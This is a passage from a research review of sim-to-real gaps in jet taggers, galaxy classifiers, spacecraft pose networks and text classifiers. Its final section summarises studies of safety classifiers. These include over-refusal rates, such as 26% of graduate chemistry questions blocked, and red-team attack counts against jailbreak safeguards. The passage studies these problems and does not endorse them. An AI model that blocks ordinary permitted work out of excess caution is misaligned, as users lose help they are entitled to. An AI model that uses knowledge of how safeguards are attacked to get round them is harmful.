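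The twelve comparisons covered three types of jet, two acceptance thresholds and both alternatives. GN2's ratio was closer to 1 in seven of them and DL1d's in three, with two ties. For b-jets, GN2's ratios were all within 2% of 1. The clearest exception to GN2's good results was charm jets with Herwig at the 70% threshold, where its ratio was 0.904 and DL1d's was 0.951. But GN2 accepts so few charm jets that this change still involves fewer jets than DL1d's smaller relative change.

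These results don't contradict those of Gambhir and colleagues. DL1d is also a deep network, so ATLAS didn't compare a complex tagger with a simple one. The task may matter more than the tagger's complexity. The distance a bottom particle travels depends largely on its lifetime, which physicists have measured well, whereas quark and gluon taggers depend on the pattern of radiation, which differs between simulators. GN2's additional training tasks may also have helped it learn real physical features, but ATLAS tested their effect on accuracy, not on generator dependence.

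Kumari and Sarkar (2026), in *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Top Taggers from JetClass to a Full-Simulation Z'→tt̄ Search*, trained seven top-quark taggers on jets from a fast, simplified detector simulation. They then applied the taggers, without retraining, to a detailed simulation of CMS, another large LHC experiment, in a search for a hypothetical heavy particle. The detailed simulation included pileup, the debris from other collisions that happen at almost the same moment.

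Every tagger's AUC fell by 0.065 to 0.085, but the three transformers still ranked highest and the simplest tagger, a set of decision trees, still ranked last. The gap between the best transformer and the decision trees grew from 0.024 to 0.041. The order of the transformers changed, and the one that did best on the original test came third in the search.

Much of the loss probably came from a change in the task. The training jets contained all the decay products of a top quark, but only 44% of the jets in the search did for the lightest hypothetical particle. On those complete jets, the taggers' AUC was between 0.953 and 0.988. Pileup had only a modest effect. Since Pythia simulated the shower in both datasets, the experiment provides little evidence about the differences between simulators that Gambhir and colleagues studied.

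Kumari and Sarkar also found that a tagger can become much less useful even when its AUC falls only slightly. A search for a rare particle has to reject nearly all ordinary jets. When the taggers rejected 90% of the background, the best transformer gave a signal 1.3 times as significant as that of the decision trees. At 99.9% rejection, it was 3.3 times as significant. A resilience measure based on AUC could therefore miss changes in performance at the high rejection rates such a search needs.

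### Adversarial training against simulator errors

Another approach is to make the tagger less sensitive to small errors in the simulation, whatever they are. In *Improving Robustness of Jet Tagging Algorithms with Adversarial Training*, Stein, Coubez and colleagues (2022) used adversarial attacks as a stand-in for such errors. A simulator might get each of a jet's many properties slightly wrong, by too little to notice in a plot of any one property, and an adversarial attack changes jets in a similar way.

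Their tagger, a network with 184 inputs and five hidden layers, sorted 11.5 million simulated jets into bottom, charm and light. They rescaled each input to a standard deviation of 1. The attack took a single step, moving the inputs by a fixed amount ε in whichever direction increased the tagger's loss. They left whole-number inputs (such as the number of tracks) alone and limited every change to 25% of the original value. Even at ε = 0.05, the distributions of the individual inputs changed by no more than 10 to 20%, which is how much simulations typically differ from real data.

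The attack lowered the tagger's AUC for bottom versus light jets from 0.946 to 0.883. At a threshold that accepts 1% of light jets, the share of bottom jets it found fell from 73% to 60%. With longer training, the AUC rose on ordinary jets but fell on attacked ones, much as the quadratic network's worst-case loss on the concentric spheres rose while its average loss fell.

Stein and colleagues then trained the same network on attacked jets only, with ε = 0.01. Its AUC on ordinary jets was practically unchanged, and its performance fell much less under attack. For charm against light jets, the attack reduced the ordinary network's performance by about 21% and the adversarially trained network's by 8.2%.

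Stein and colleagues looked for an explanation in how the attack changed one important input, a signed measure of how far a track passes from the collision point. Against the ordinary network, the attack pushed light jets towards the positive values typical of b-jets, and b-jets towards negative values. Against the adversarially trained network, it moved jets in both directions about equally. They suggest that adversarial training had flattened the loss around each jet, so no direction clearly raised it the most. A single-step attack can also fail for other reasons, and they left stronger attacks to later work.

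A more basic problem is that simulator errors, unlike the attack's changes, aren't chosen to fool a tagger. The attack also changed related inputs independently, so it could alter a track without updating the summary quantities calculated from it, producing a jet that could not exist. Robustness to such changes might therefore have little to do with performance on real jets.

Stein (2023), in *A modern framework for jet tagger development*, made a first comparison with real collisions. She trained two versions of the Particle Transformer, one normally and one adversarially, and they performed similarly in simulation. She then applied both to a selection of mostly light jets from CMS's 2017 data and compared each tagger's score distribution with the one from simulated events.

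The scores of the adversarially trained version agreed much better with the simulation. Stein notes the same pattern in earlier results for smaller networks. The comparison covers one selection of events and includes only statistical uncertainties. It also measures agreement, not accuracy, and a tagger that gave every jet the same score would agree perfectly. The result is encouraging mainly because the two versions were about equally accurate in simulation.

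### Correction factors from real jets

Physicists can use a tagger that performs differently in simulation and in reality, as long as they can measure the difference. They measure it with control samples, sets of real collisions selected so that other evidence reveals what kind of jets they contain.

For b-jets, ATLAS selects collisions with exactly one electron, one muon of opposite charge and two jets. About 90% of these come from a pair of top quarks, each of which decays into a bottom quark and other particles. Physicists then count how many of the b-jets the tagger accepts, using further samples to estimate how many of the selected jets are not b-jets. If it accepts 68% of real b-jets and 70% of simulated ones, the correction factor is 68/70, or 0.97. Later analyses multiply the simulated rate by this factor.

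ATLAS measures charm jets in top-quark events where a W boson decays into a charm quark and a strange quark, and light jets in events where they are produced alongside a Z boson. It used these measurements to confirm that GN2 also outperforms DL1d in real collisions. At the 70% threshold, GN2 was 3.5 times as good at rejecting charm jets and 1.8 times as good at rejecting light jets, close to the improvement in simulation.

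Quark and gluon jets are harder to calibrate because no selection gives a nearly pure sample of either. ATLAS instead uses two mixtures. In events with two main jets, the one closer to the direction of the beam is more likely to be a quark jet. Suppose that 70% of these "forward" jets and 40% of the remaining "central" jets are quark jets, and that a tagger accepts 45% of the forward jets and 30% of the central ones. If q and g are the shares of quark and gluon jets it accepts, then

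0.7q + 0.3g = 0.45 and 0.4q + 0.6g = 0.30,

which gives q = 0.6 and g = 0.1.

But the shares of quark jets in the two mixtures come from Pythia. If Pythia put the forward share at 65% instead of the true 70%, the same calculation would give q = 0.66 and g = 0.06. ATLAS therefore prefers a newer method called jet topics, which finds the range of scores where one kind of jet is rarest and uses it to calculate how much of one mixture to subtract from the other. This would need no simulation if one range of scores contained only quark jets and another only gluon jets. Neither range is quite pure, so ATLAS still takes a smaller correction from simulation.

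The correction factors for a tagger set to accept half of simulated quark jets ranged from 0.88 to 1.30, depending on the jet's momentum and direction, with uncertainties of 10% to 70%. The factors for the share of gluon jets correctly rejected ranged from 0.61 to 1.05, with uncertainties of 10% to 95%. Most of the factors are consistent with 1, but some are uncertain enough that the sim-to-real gap could still be substantial. The choice of shower model was the largest theoretical source of uncertainty.

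Some searches look for jets that no control sample contains. A hypothetical heavy particle might decay into four or more quarks whose sprays merge into one jet, and known particles rarely produce anything similar. In *A method for correcting the substructure of multiprong jets* (2025), the CMS Collaboration corrects simulations of such jets one spray at a time. It compares the pattern of radiation around single quarks in real and simulated W-boson jets, which contain two quarks each. It then gives each simulated spray a weight based on the difference, and multiplies these weights to get the jet's weight.

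CMS could check this on real top-quark jets, which contain three quarks. For jets with more quarks, it used a second simulator in place of real data. It derived a correction from Pythia to Herwig using top-quark events, applied it to Pythia jets with four to six quarks, and found that the corrected jets matched Herwig's within the method's uncertainties. This shows that the correction transfers from simple jets to complicated ones, at least when the difference being corrected resembles the one between Pythia and Herwig.

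### Galaxies in noisier images

Switching from Pythia to Herwig changes many features of a jet at once, so the jet studies can't isolate the effect of noisy measurement. In *DeepAdversaries*, Ćiprijanović, Kafkes and colleagues (2021) came closer to isolating it by changing only the exposure time of simulated telescope images. They took galaxies from IllustrisTNG100, a simulation of how gas, stars and dark matter evolve, and used a formula based on how each galaxy's light is distributed to classify it as spiral, elliptical or merging.

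They then imitated images from the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which is designed to photograph the sky repeatedly for ten years. They made two versions of each image, one with the noise expected after ten years of observation and one with the noise expected after one year. With a tenth of the exposure, the signal is about 3.2 times weaker relative to the noise. Both versions had the same galaxies, labels and type of noise.

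Ćiprijanović and colleagues trained a small network with 1.2 million parameters and ResNet18, a standard design with 11.2 million, on labelled ten-year images. They also trained each network with domain adaptation, a family of methods for making a classifier work on a second kind of data. Their version uses unlabelled one-year images and adds a penalty to the training loss when the network's internal representations of these images, taken as a group, differ from those of the ten-year images. This favours features that look similar at both noise levels.

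| Network | Training | Ten-year images | One-year images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Ordinary | 72% | 43% |
| ResNet18 | Domain adaptation | 82% | 66% |
| Small network | Ordinary | 70% | 48% |
| Small network | Domain adaptation | 69% | 57% |

After ordinary training, ResNet18 classified most of the noisier images as mergers. Its accuracy on them was barely higher than the 41% or so that a program would score by always answering "spiral". This is direct evidence that a classifier trained on cleaner images can fail on noisier ones even when nothing else changes. The larger network lost more accuracy than the smaller one, as in the jet studies, but that could be chance, since there were only two networks and one random starting point for each.

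Domain adaptation helped both networks handle noise. ResNet18 also became more accurate on the ten-year images, which Ćiprijanović and colleagues attribute to less overfitting, so some of its improvement on the noisier images was not due to handling noise better. A fairer measure is the share of its accuracy that each network kept on the noisier images, which rose from 60% to 80% for ResNet18 and from 69% to 83% for the small network.

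Ćiprijanović and colleagues didn't train a network on labelled one-year images, although the simulation could have supplied the labels. That comparison would have shown how much of the remaining loss came from the training data and how much from information destroyed by the noise. Domain adaptation has the advantage that it can still use the noisier images when they are real and unlabelled.

They also tested changes to a single pixel, as a stand-in for cosmic rays, faulty detectors and compression errors. A search program looked for the one pixel and the new value that would make the network give a wrong answer. Domain adaptation did little to prevent this, and the search still succeeded on 136 of 150 images.

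Ćiprijanović and colleagues nevertheless conclude that domain adaptation made ResNet18 more robust to such changes, because the search needed more steps and the altered images ended up 2.3 times as far from the originals in the network's internal representation. The distance is weak evidence because training can stretch the whole representation without making errors harder to cause. The average distance between the ten-year and one-year versions of a galaxy also grew, by a factor of about 1.5.

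The one-pixel results also don't show how often a real fault would cause an error. *Robustness of deep learning algorithms in astronomy* (Ćiprijanović, Perdue and colleagues, 2021), a shorter paper on the same experiments, calls the attack a worst case.

The noise results are more relevant to real observations, although both sets of images were simulated. Ćiprijanović and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which a classifier trained with domain adaptation on simulated merging galaxies performed well on real images from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey.

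## Spacecraft pose estimation: rendered training images, real test images

In spacecraft pose estimation, a program uses a single greyscale image to estimate a satellite's position relative to the camera and its orientation. A spacecraft sent to repair or remove another one needs this information, and a dead satellite can't transmit it. Developers train their networks on renderings because labelled photographs of a particular satellite in orbit hardly exist. Unlike real jets, however, real images of a satellite can have known labels, because engineers can photograph a model in a laboratory and measure its pose exactly. This allows a direct test of how networks trained on renderings perform on real images.

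Pose estimation is a regression task, so every estimate is off by some distance and some angle. The sim-to-real gap appears as larger errors on real images than on rendered ones.

### Photographs of a mockup

*Satellite Pose Estimation Challenge* (Kisantal, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) describes SPEED, the first public dataset for training networks to estimate spacecraft pose. It has about 15,000 renderings of Tango, a satellite from the PRISMA mission, and 300 test photographs of a full-size mockup. The photographs show the mockup from a limited range of angles at distances of 2.8 to 4.7 metres, while the renderings show the satellite at distances up to about 40 metres. A difference in error between renderings and photographs could therefore come from the poses as well as the look of the images.

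*SPEED+* (Park, Märtens and colleagues, 2021) removed most of this ambiguity with a larger dataset of 59,960 renderings and 9,531 photographs. One robot arm held a half-size mockup, another moved the camera, and tracking cameras helped measure the pose. The 6,740 "lightbox" photographs were taken under diffuse light, like sunlight reflected from the Earth, and the 2,791 "sunlamp" photographs under a strong beam that imitates direct sunlight. The renderings cover the same range of positions as the photographs, so the main remaining difference is appearance.

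Park and colleagues replaced the laboratory background in the lightbox photographs with stars or pictures of the Earth, then added blur and noise. They also discarded sunlamp images in which glare was too strong for a person to estimate the pose, so the test may be easier than estimating pose in direct sunlight in orbit.

Light and surfaces seem to be a larger problem here than noise. The renderings include added blur and noise, so a complete lack of noise, one suspected fault of generated images, can't explain the gap. Dolgov (2026), in *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, explains that the renderer shades foil and metal with a fast approximate formula. It misses the sharp highlights, hard shadows and saturated pixels that direct light produces. According to *NeRF-based Spacecraft Reconstruction from Monocular Imagery Under Illumination Variability and Pose Uncertainty*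 (2026), the 3D model of Tango used for the renderings also lacks surface details such as the foil insulation.

Park and colleagues measured the gap with several existing networks. One network, trained on renderings, had an average rotation error of 3.7° on renderings, 44.5° on lightbox photographs and 81.0° on sunlamp photographs. When they trained it on photographs from each set instead, its error on held-out photographs was 6.2° for lightbox and 5.3° for sunlamp. The photographs therefore contained the information needed to estimate the pose despite the harsh light, and the network trained on renderings failed because it hadn't learned to use that information.

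### The 2019 challenge and misleading ratios

Forty-eight teams entered a challenge on SPEED in 2019. For each image, the score was the rotation error in radians plus the position error as a share of the distance to the spacecraft, so lower was better. The organisers ranked the teams on renderings but also scored them on the photographs. The table shows five of the top ten teams.

| Rank and team | Renderings | Photographs | Ratio |
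|---|---|---|---|
| 1. UniAdelaide | 0.0094 | 0.3752 | 39.9 |
| 2. EPFL_cvlab | 0.0215 | 0.1140 | 5.3 |
| 3. pedro_fairspace | 0.0571 | 0.1555 | 2.7 |
| 4. Team_Platypus | 0.0703 | 1.7201 | 24.5 |
| 10. jblumenkamp | 0.8859 | 4.2418 | 4.8 |

The winner's score was about 40 times worse on photographs than on rendered images, and the runner-up had the best score on photographs. Both teams trained networks to find fixed points on the satellite, such as its corners, and then calculated the pose that would put those points where the networks had found them. Since both used this keypoint method instead of estimating the pose directly, that choice doesn't explain why their results on photographs differed.

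The ratio of a team's error on photographs to its error on renderings is a poor guide to robustness, because it penalises a team for doing well on renderings. The tenth-placed team had a ratio of only 4.8, far below the winner's, but its score on photographs was 11 times worse. In an extreme case that Dolgov gives from SPEED+, a program that ignores the image and always returns the same pose scores 2.59 on renderings and 2.57 on sunlamp photographs. Its ratio is about 1, which would imply perfect robustness.

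### Which improvements carried over

Dolgov asked which improvements on SPEED+ renderings also reduce errors on photographs. He used a deliberately simple method in which a small new network, called the head, converts features from a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet directly into a pose. He either froze the ResNet or retrained its last stage, and trained with or without augmentation (random alterations of the training images). He ran each of the four combinations with three random seeds, and used only renderings to choose which version of each network to keep.

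Random guessing provides a baseline for interpreting errors this large. The angle θ between two random orientations has the probability density (1 − cos θ)/π, so the average error from guessing would be π/2 + 2/π, or 2.207 radians (about 126°). This average exceeds 90° because far more orientations lie at large angles from a given one than at small angles.

The table gives average rotation errors in radians. It includes an earlier frozen network that was trained on fewer renderings and used only the ResNet's 1,000 ImageNet class scores as features. The other networks were trained on 28,000 renderings and used 2,048 richer features.

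| ResNet | Renderings used | Augmentation | Synthetic test | Lightbox | Sunlamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 4,000 | No | 1.65 | 1.96 | 2.04 |
| Frozen | 28,000 | No | 1.03 | 1.76 | 1.99 |
| Frozen | 28,000 | Yes | 1.18 | 1.71 | 1.88 |
| Last stage retrained | 28,000 | No | 0.32 | 1.17 | 1.53 |
| Last stage retrained | 28,000 | Yes | 0.32 | 0.99 | 1.47 |

More data and richer features together cut the error on rendered images by 0.62 radians, each contributing about half. The error on sunlamp photographs fell by only 0.05 radians, less than twice its standard deviation between seeds. The improved network beat guessing by 1.18 radians on rendered images but by only 0.22 on sunlamp photographs.

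Retraining the last stage cut the synthetic error by another 0.71 radians, and this time much of the improvement carried over to the photographs. The error fell 83% as much on the lightbox images and 63% as much on the sunlamp images. Dolgov concludes that the source of an improvement matters as much as its size. With a frozen ResNet, the head can only recombine features learned from everyday photographs. Retraining can produce features suited to the satellite, and these seem to remain partly useful under different light.

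The retrained networks also differed in their normalisation statistics, the averages and spreads a network uses to rescale its internal values. Recalculating these statistics from renderings, without retraining any weights, made the frozen network worse on all three test sets, so they alone don't explain the improvement.

But the experiment can't fully separate the effect of how a network was improved from the effect of how accurate it became. Among the frozen networks that kept their original statistics, a one-radian drop in synthetic error went with a drop of only 0.11 in sunlamp error. The best of these networks still had a synthetic error of 0.93, far above the retrained networks' 0.32. Sunlamp error might fall slowly until a network is fairly accurate and then fall faster, however it became accurate. Testing a frozen network with a synthetic error near 0.32 would settle this, but Dolgov's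 frozen features may be too limited to reach that error.

### Domain randomisation and augmentation

Developers can respond to an inaccurate simulator by deliberately varying its output, a technique called domain randomisation. *Bridging the Domain Gap for Flight-Ready Spaceborne Vision* (Park and D'Amico, 2024) describes it as randomising training images so that real ones look like another random variation. Developers can change textures and lights before rendering or alter the finished images. The latter is also a form of augmentation.

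The main alternative is domain adaptation, which the galaxy classifiers used. However, Park and D'Amico point out that a mission normally has no real images to adapt to until it reaches its target. The European Space Agency (ESA) nevertheless released the unlabelled test photographs for the 2021 SPEED+ challenge so that entrants could try more techniques.

Park and colleagues repainted training images in random artistic styles. This lowered their network's rotation error from 44.5° to 36.1° on lightbox photographs and from 81.0° to 62.9° on sunlamp photographs, but most of the sim-to-real gap remained.

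Dolgov's augmentation changed brightness and contrast, added blur, noise and a soft patch of glare, and erased small areas. In networks with a retrained last stage, it reduced the error on lightbox photographs by 0.17 to 0.19 radians for every seed. On sunlamp photographs, it increased the error by 0.12 radians for one seed and reduced it by 0.27 and 0.05 for the other two.

Dolgov's explanation is that the alterations resembled diffuse light, which varies smoothly across an image, but not the sharp highlights and shadows of a direct beam. Measurements of the images support this only in part. Augmentation brought the distribution of pixel brightness slightly closer to both sets of photographs, and the result was closer to lightbox than to the other set. But the contrast between neighbouring pixels, where highlights and shadow edges should show, became less like either set. Dark backgrounds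 dominate both measurements, so they may reveal little about the satellite itself.

The explanation also has to account for the frozen networks, where augmentation helped more on sunlamp than on lightbox. Dolgov suggests that a retrained network learns features biased by the altered images, whereas a frozen one can adjust only its head. He removed the blur and noise, and then also the glare patch, but the sunlamp results still varied too much to show which alteration mattered. Repeating one run on different hardware changed the sunlamp error by 0.14 radians, as much as the effects he was looking for.

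Three seeds are also too few to establish that augmentation helped less on sunlamp than on lightbox. Sunlamp results improved by an average of 0.07 radians, with a standard error of about 0.11, so the true improvement could quite possibly be as large as on lightbox. The reliable finding is that augmentation helped the retrained networks under diffuse light.

### Confidence calibrated on renderings

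A spacecraft could avoid acting on a bad estimate if the estimate came with a trustworthy range of error. Conformal prediction calculates such a range for any trained network. Dolgov recorded the network's rotation error on 1,000 renderings that he hadn't used in training, and took the 901st smallest error as the limit. For a new image, the method returns every orientation within that angle of the network's estimate, a region he calls a cone.

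If the new image comes from the same source as the 1,000 renderings, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 901. This holds for any network, because a less accurate one gets a wider cone. The guarantee applies to the average over images, so coverage can fall below 90% for particular kinds of image. In Dolgov's tests, a similar 90% region for position contained the true position for 93% of the nearest fifth of rendered targets but only 81% of the farthest fifth.

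The guarantee no longer applies when the images come from a different source. For the networks with a retrained last stage, the cones extended about 0.5 radians from the estimate and covered 89% to 91% of errors on new renderings, but only 21% to 38% on lightbox photographs and 9% to 15% on sunlamp photographs. To cover 90% of sunlamp errors, the cone for the version without augmentation would have to extend about 2.8 radians, enough to contain 78% of all possible orientations.

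The frozen networks had higher coverage, between 53% and 71% on sunlamp photographs, but only because their cones contained about half of all orientations. As with the 2019 ratios, a network can look more robust because it was less accurate on renderings.

Dolgov also recalculated the normalisation statistics of the retrained stage from unlabelled photographs. On average, this reduced rotation errors by 0.09 radians on lightbox and 0.16 on sunlamp. Sunlamp coverage still reached only 11% to 20% because the cone was still calculated from renderings.

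Dolgov's cones don't use any confidence signal from the network. Every image gets a cone of the same size, so coverage is the share of images with an error below about 0.5 radians. The experiment shows that a limit calculated from renderings is wrong for photographs. It doesn't show that the network gives no sign of which estimates are bad, so it doesn't support Dolgov's description of the network as failing without knowing it.

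In *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026) used a network that finds 11 points on the satellite and gives a probability for each location. They calculated a disk around each point, making it wider where the probability was lower, and kept every pose that would place all 11 points inside their disks. When no pose fits, the empty result serves as a warning, but the method fails silently when some poses fit and the true one isn't among them.

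With disks calculated from renderings, the nominal 90% regions covered 80.4% of lightbox photographs and 66.0% of sunlamp photographs. Silent failures made up 8.0% and 18.1% of the images, respectively. Regions meant to cover 95% did so on both sets, but regions meant to cover 70% covered only 10.4% of lightbox photographs and 1.5% of sunlamp photographs. This is probably because most renderings have very small errors and a few have large ones. The small errors set the 70% limit, which few photographs meet, and the large errors set the 95% limit.

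Chenni and colleagues then used a second network to make the calibration renderings look like photographs. This changes textures and light but leaves the satellite in place, so the known poses remain correct. Coverage at the 90% level rose to about 93% on both sets, and silent failures fell to about 3%. However, the disks became much larger, with the typical radius in two examples growing from about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111. The method also learned the look of the photographs from unlabelled images in the same sets as the test images, and a mission might not have such images. Without labelled photographs, nobody can check whether the altered renderings are close enough to real photographs for the guarantee to hold.

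### Stronger networks

Dolgov is the study's only author and tested one simple method on one benchmark, though he committed to his predictions for the later experiments before seeing their results. His best networks had average errors of about 57° on lightbox photographs and 84° on sunlamp photographs, so he presents them as a diagnostic tool rather than a usable navigation system. Other methods do far better, including *FastPose-ViT* (2025), which also estimates the pose directly. *Vision Foundation Models with Synthetic-Only Training for Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (Church and Nikolian, 2026) uses keypoints and reports the lowest errors its authors know of. EagerNet (2023) held the previous record.

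| Method | Real images in training | Lightbox | Sunlamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolgov, retrained with augmentation | None | 57° | 84° |
| *FastPose-ViT* | None | 12.3° | 18.3° |
| Best 2021 challenge entry for each set | Unlabelled | 3.19° | 2.73° |
| EagerNet | None | 1.75° | 2.66° |
| Church and Nikolian | None | 1.17° | 1.56° |

The conditions differ between rows. For example, Church and Nikolian cropped each image around the satellite's known location, which a complete system would have to find. They also chose their settings using the test photographs, because SPEED+ has no real images for that purpose. As a check, they chose a single network's settings using half of the photographs and tested it on the other half, with errors of 1.22° and 1.52°.

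These results show that training a network only on renderings doesn't always lead to large errors on photographs, even under harsh light. Church and Nikolian started with an 840-million-parameter network that had already learned general visual features from a large collection of images, then trained a small number of added weights on renderings.

Their controls agree with Dolgov's finding about frozen features. A frozen 303-million-parameter version had errors of 15.5° on lightbox and 24.5° on sunlamp, and fine-tuning reduced them to 1.9° and 2.3°. But a modern network with only 22 million parameters, fine-tuned in the same way, still had errors of 8.0° and 8.9°, so fine-tuning alone isn't enough.

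Confidence was also more informative in these networks. For the 303-million-parameter version, typical confidence was about 0.9 on ordinary estimates and 0.4 on those wrong by more than 30°. Discarding the 2% of photographs with the lowest confidence removed every such error from the 840-million-parameter version, although Church and Nikolian found this cutoff only after seeing the errors. A confidence score can therefore rank estimates usefully on real images even when calibration on renderings does not give the intended coverage.

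All of these tests use a mockup, whose materials differ from those of the real satellite. Park and D'Amico also tested their networks on 25 photographs of Tango taken in orbit. Most networks did better on these than on the mockup. One small network had an error of 2.3° in orbit, compared with 5.1° on lightbox and 9.3° on sunlamp. Another had errors of 6.8° and 10.6° on the mockup but 37.9° in orbit. With so few photographs, a few very bad estimates could account for the 37.9° error.

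## Text classifiers: generated training examples and mistaken automated judges

Developers of text classifiers, like spacecraft engineers, are short of real examples. A classifier that flags requests for help with chemical weapons needs many examples of such requests, but genuine ones are rare, so developers often ask a large language model (LLM), a program trained to continue text, to write them. They usually choose the label first and then prompt the LLM for text to match, so some labels can be wrong, as with generated pictures.

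Researchers also use LLMs to grade safety tests. A test can produce thousands of answers to harmful requests, too many for people to read, so another model, called a judge, decides whether each answer is unsafe.

### Imitating human attacks

A program can slightly brighten a photograph of a cat and keep the label "cat", but altered text is harder to label correctly because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) tested whether a language model could produce more useful attacks by imitating human-written ones.

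In Sinha and colleagues' main task, a classifier reads two short texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Other researchers had collected human attacks in three rounds. In each round, people wrote hypotheses that fooled the current classifier, and the researchers then trained a stronger one on them. Sinha and colleagues trained a classifier on ordinary examples and the first round of attacks, then added synthetic attacks based only on that round to the training data and measured accuracy on the second and third rounds.

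They compared several ways of making the synthetic attacks. TextFooler, an existing program, replaces important words with similar ones. "Direct imitation" trains a language model on the human attacks, then has it write a hypothesis for a given premise and label. "Imitation and controlled exploration" adds a small classifier that steers each word towards the intended label. In practice, this method mostly recombines phrases from the human attacks.

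| Synthetic attacks added | Correct labels | Attack success rate | Accuracy, round 2 | Accuracy, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| TextFooler | 51% | 98% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| Direct imitation | 39% | 87% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| Imitation and controlled exploration | 78% | 88% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

The attack success rates are for the classifier trained without synthetic attacks and count only correctly labelled examples. Guessing among the three possible answers would give an accuracy of about a third, and even the best classifiers here did only moderately better.

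Sinha and colleagues conclude that neither a high attack success rate nor a low rate of wrong labels shows which synthetic attacks will be useful for training. The table supports the claim about success rate well, since TextFooler fooled the classifier most often, yet training on its output lowered accuracy in round 2 and hardly changed it in round 3.

The evidence on wrong labels is weaker because it rests on the comparison between TextFooler and direct imitation. Sinha and colleagues checked only 100 examples of each, so the difference of 12 percentage points has a standard error of about 7 points. The set with the cleanest labels also did best in round 2 and about as well as direct imitation in round 3, so cleaner labels may still help when the examples are otherwise similar, as the theory of label noise suggests.

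Surprisingly, direct imitation helped even though only 39% of its labels were right, compared with about 33% for labels chosen at random. Sinha and colleagues say that the reasons need more investigation. One control suggests that the content of the human attacks matters. When they trained the same two generators on ordinary examples instead, direct imitation no longer helped in either round, and the steered version reached only 33.7% and 33.5%.

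The gains were smaller on a second task, detecting hate speech. The steered generator raised the AUC by only 0.02 on each of the two later rounds, about the size of the standard errors, and direct imitation did not raise it. Nobody wrote new attacks against the improved classifiers, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would work against attackers who adapt to them.

### False refusals on real traffic

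*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes safeguards that the AI company Anthropic developed for its Claude models. One classifier checks the user's request, and another checks the answer as the model writes it. Either can block the exchange.

The training data start from a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted topics in plain English. For chemical weapons, for example, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted but explaining how to purify restricted chemicals is not. A language model without safety training writes requests on each topic, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes accidental refusals, and other programs translate and reword the text to add variety. Anthropic also adds harmless text from other sources so the classifiers don't learn from generated examples alone.

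Sharma and colleagues tested three versions of their classifiers on real conversations from Claude.ai. An early prototype, designed to prioritize robustness, refused about 44% of them, and an improved version refused about 1.74%. A version limited to chemical weapons raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals. The versions differed in their rules, thresholds and underlying models, so the improvement has no single cause.

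The average over all traffic hides much higher rates in chemistry. The table gives results for the chemical-weapons version.

| Harmless or ordinary text | Blocked by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% more than without them |
| Real users' conversations about chemistry | 3.4% more than without them |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions | 1.50% |
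| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions | 26.05% |

Sharma and colleagues attribute the last figure to the classifiers' limited understanding of difficult chemistry, and they found that larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms at the same level of robustness. Gaps in the training data may also contribute. The permitted chemistry topics lean towards household products, industry and school lessons, so the generated examples may include little harmless graduate-level text. Sharma and colleagues found that generating examples from the permitted topics improved robustness by over 40%, but they didn't train a comparable classifier on real text, so their results don't show whether the false alarms come specifically from using generated data.

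Detection is harder to measure on real traffic than false alarms are, because nobody knows which unflagged conversations were harmful. The chemical-weapons version of the classifier blocked over 95% of held-out attacks, compared with 14% for Claude's own safety training, but a program had assembled those attacks. The detection rate therefore comes from synthetic conversations, unlike the false-alarm rate, which comes from real ones.

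Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the next generation, which reads each answer together with the request that prompted it. They ran the final system on real traffic for a month from December 1, 2025, in a "shadow deployment", and it flagged 0.05% of requests. Some of those requests may have been harmful, so at most 0.05% of traffic was falsely flagged.

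Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with the 0.38% in the earlier paper, but their own comparison of four systems shows a smaller improvement. Their version of the previous generation refused 0.073% of real traffic, and two intermediate systems refused 0.038% and 0.036%, both less than the final system. The final system has a clearer advantage in compute, using about a thirtieth as much as the previous generation.

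These results also show how much two collections of real text can differ. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds for the previous generation and for the first of the new systems so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's traffic, the two systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%, respectively. A developer who relied on WildChat alone would have overestimated refusals by a factor of 1.4 for the older system and 2.6 for the newer one.

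To measure robustness, Anthropic paid people to attack the systems. They found 13 serious vulnerabilities in about 695,000 attempts on the previous generation and one in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. If the final system were no more robust, we would expect 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The final system is probably more robust, but these counts alone don't establish it.

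### A detector trained entirely on generated messages

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) measures the sim-to-real gap more directly. Its classifier is meant to detect conversations in which a language model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. The classifier is a probe, a very small model whose input is the numbers another language model computes while reading the text. Running the probe adds almost no computation, because the other model has to read the conversation anyway.

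McKenzie and colleagues first asked GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, but telltale words made the two kinds too easy to distinguish. They then had it write pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, and a message for each, with the two messages as similar as possible. GPT-4o also rated every message, and they discarded those with middling or uncertain ratings, along with those containing the most revealing words. Even so, a classifier that only counted words could label 88.9% of the training data correctly, relying on telltale words much as an image classifier might rely on the crisp edges around pasted road signs.

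The probe's AUC was above 0.99 on new generated messages. The probe also did well when McKenzie and colleagues trained it on generated messages in one language, tone or length and tested it on another. Its average AUC was 0.916 on six datasets from other sources, including medical records, social media posts and conversations with chatbots.

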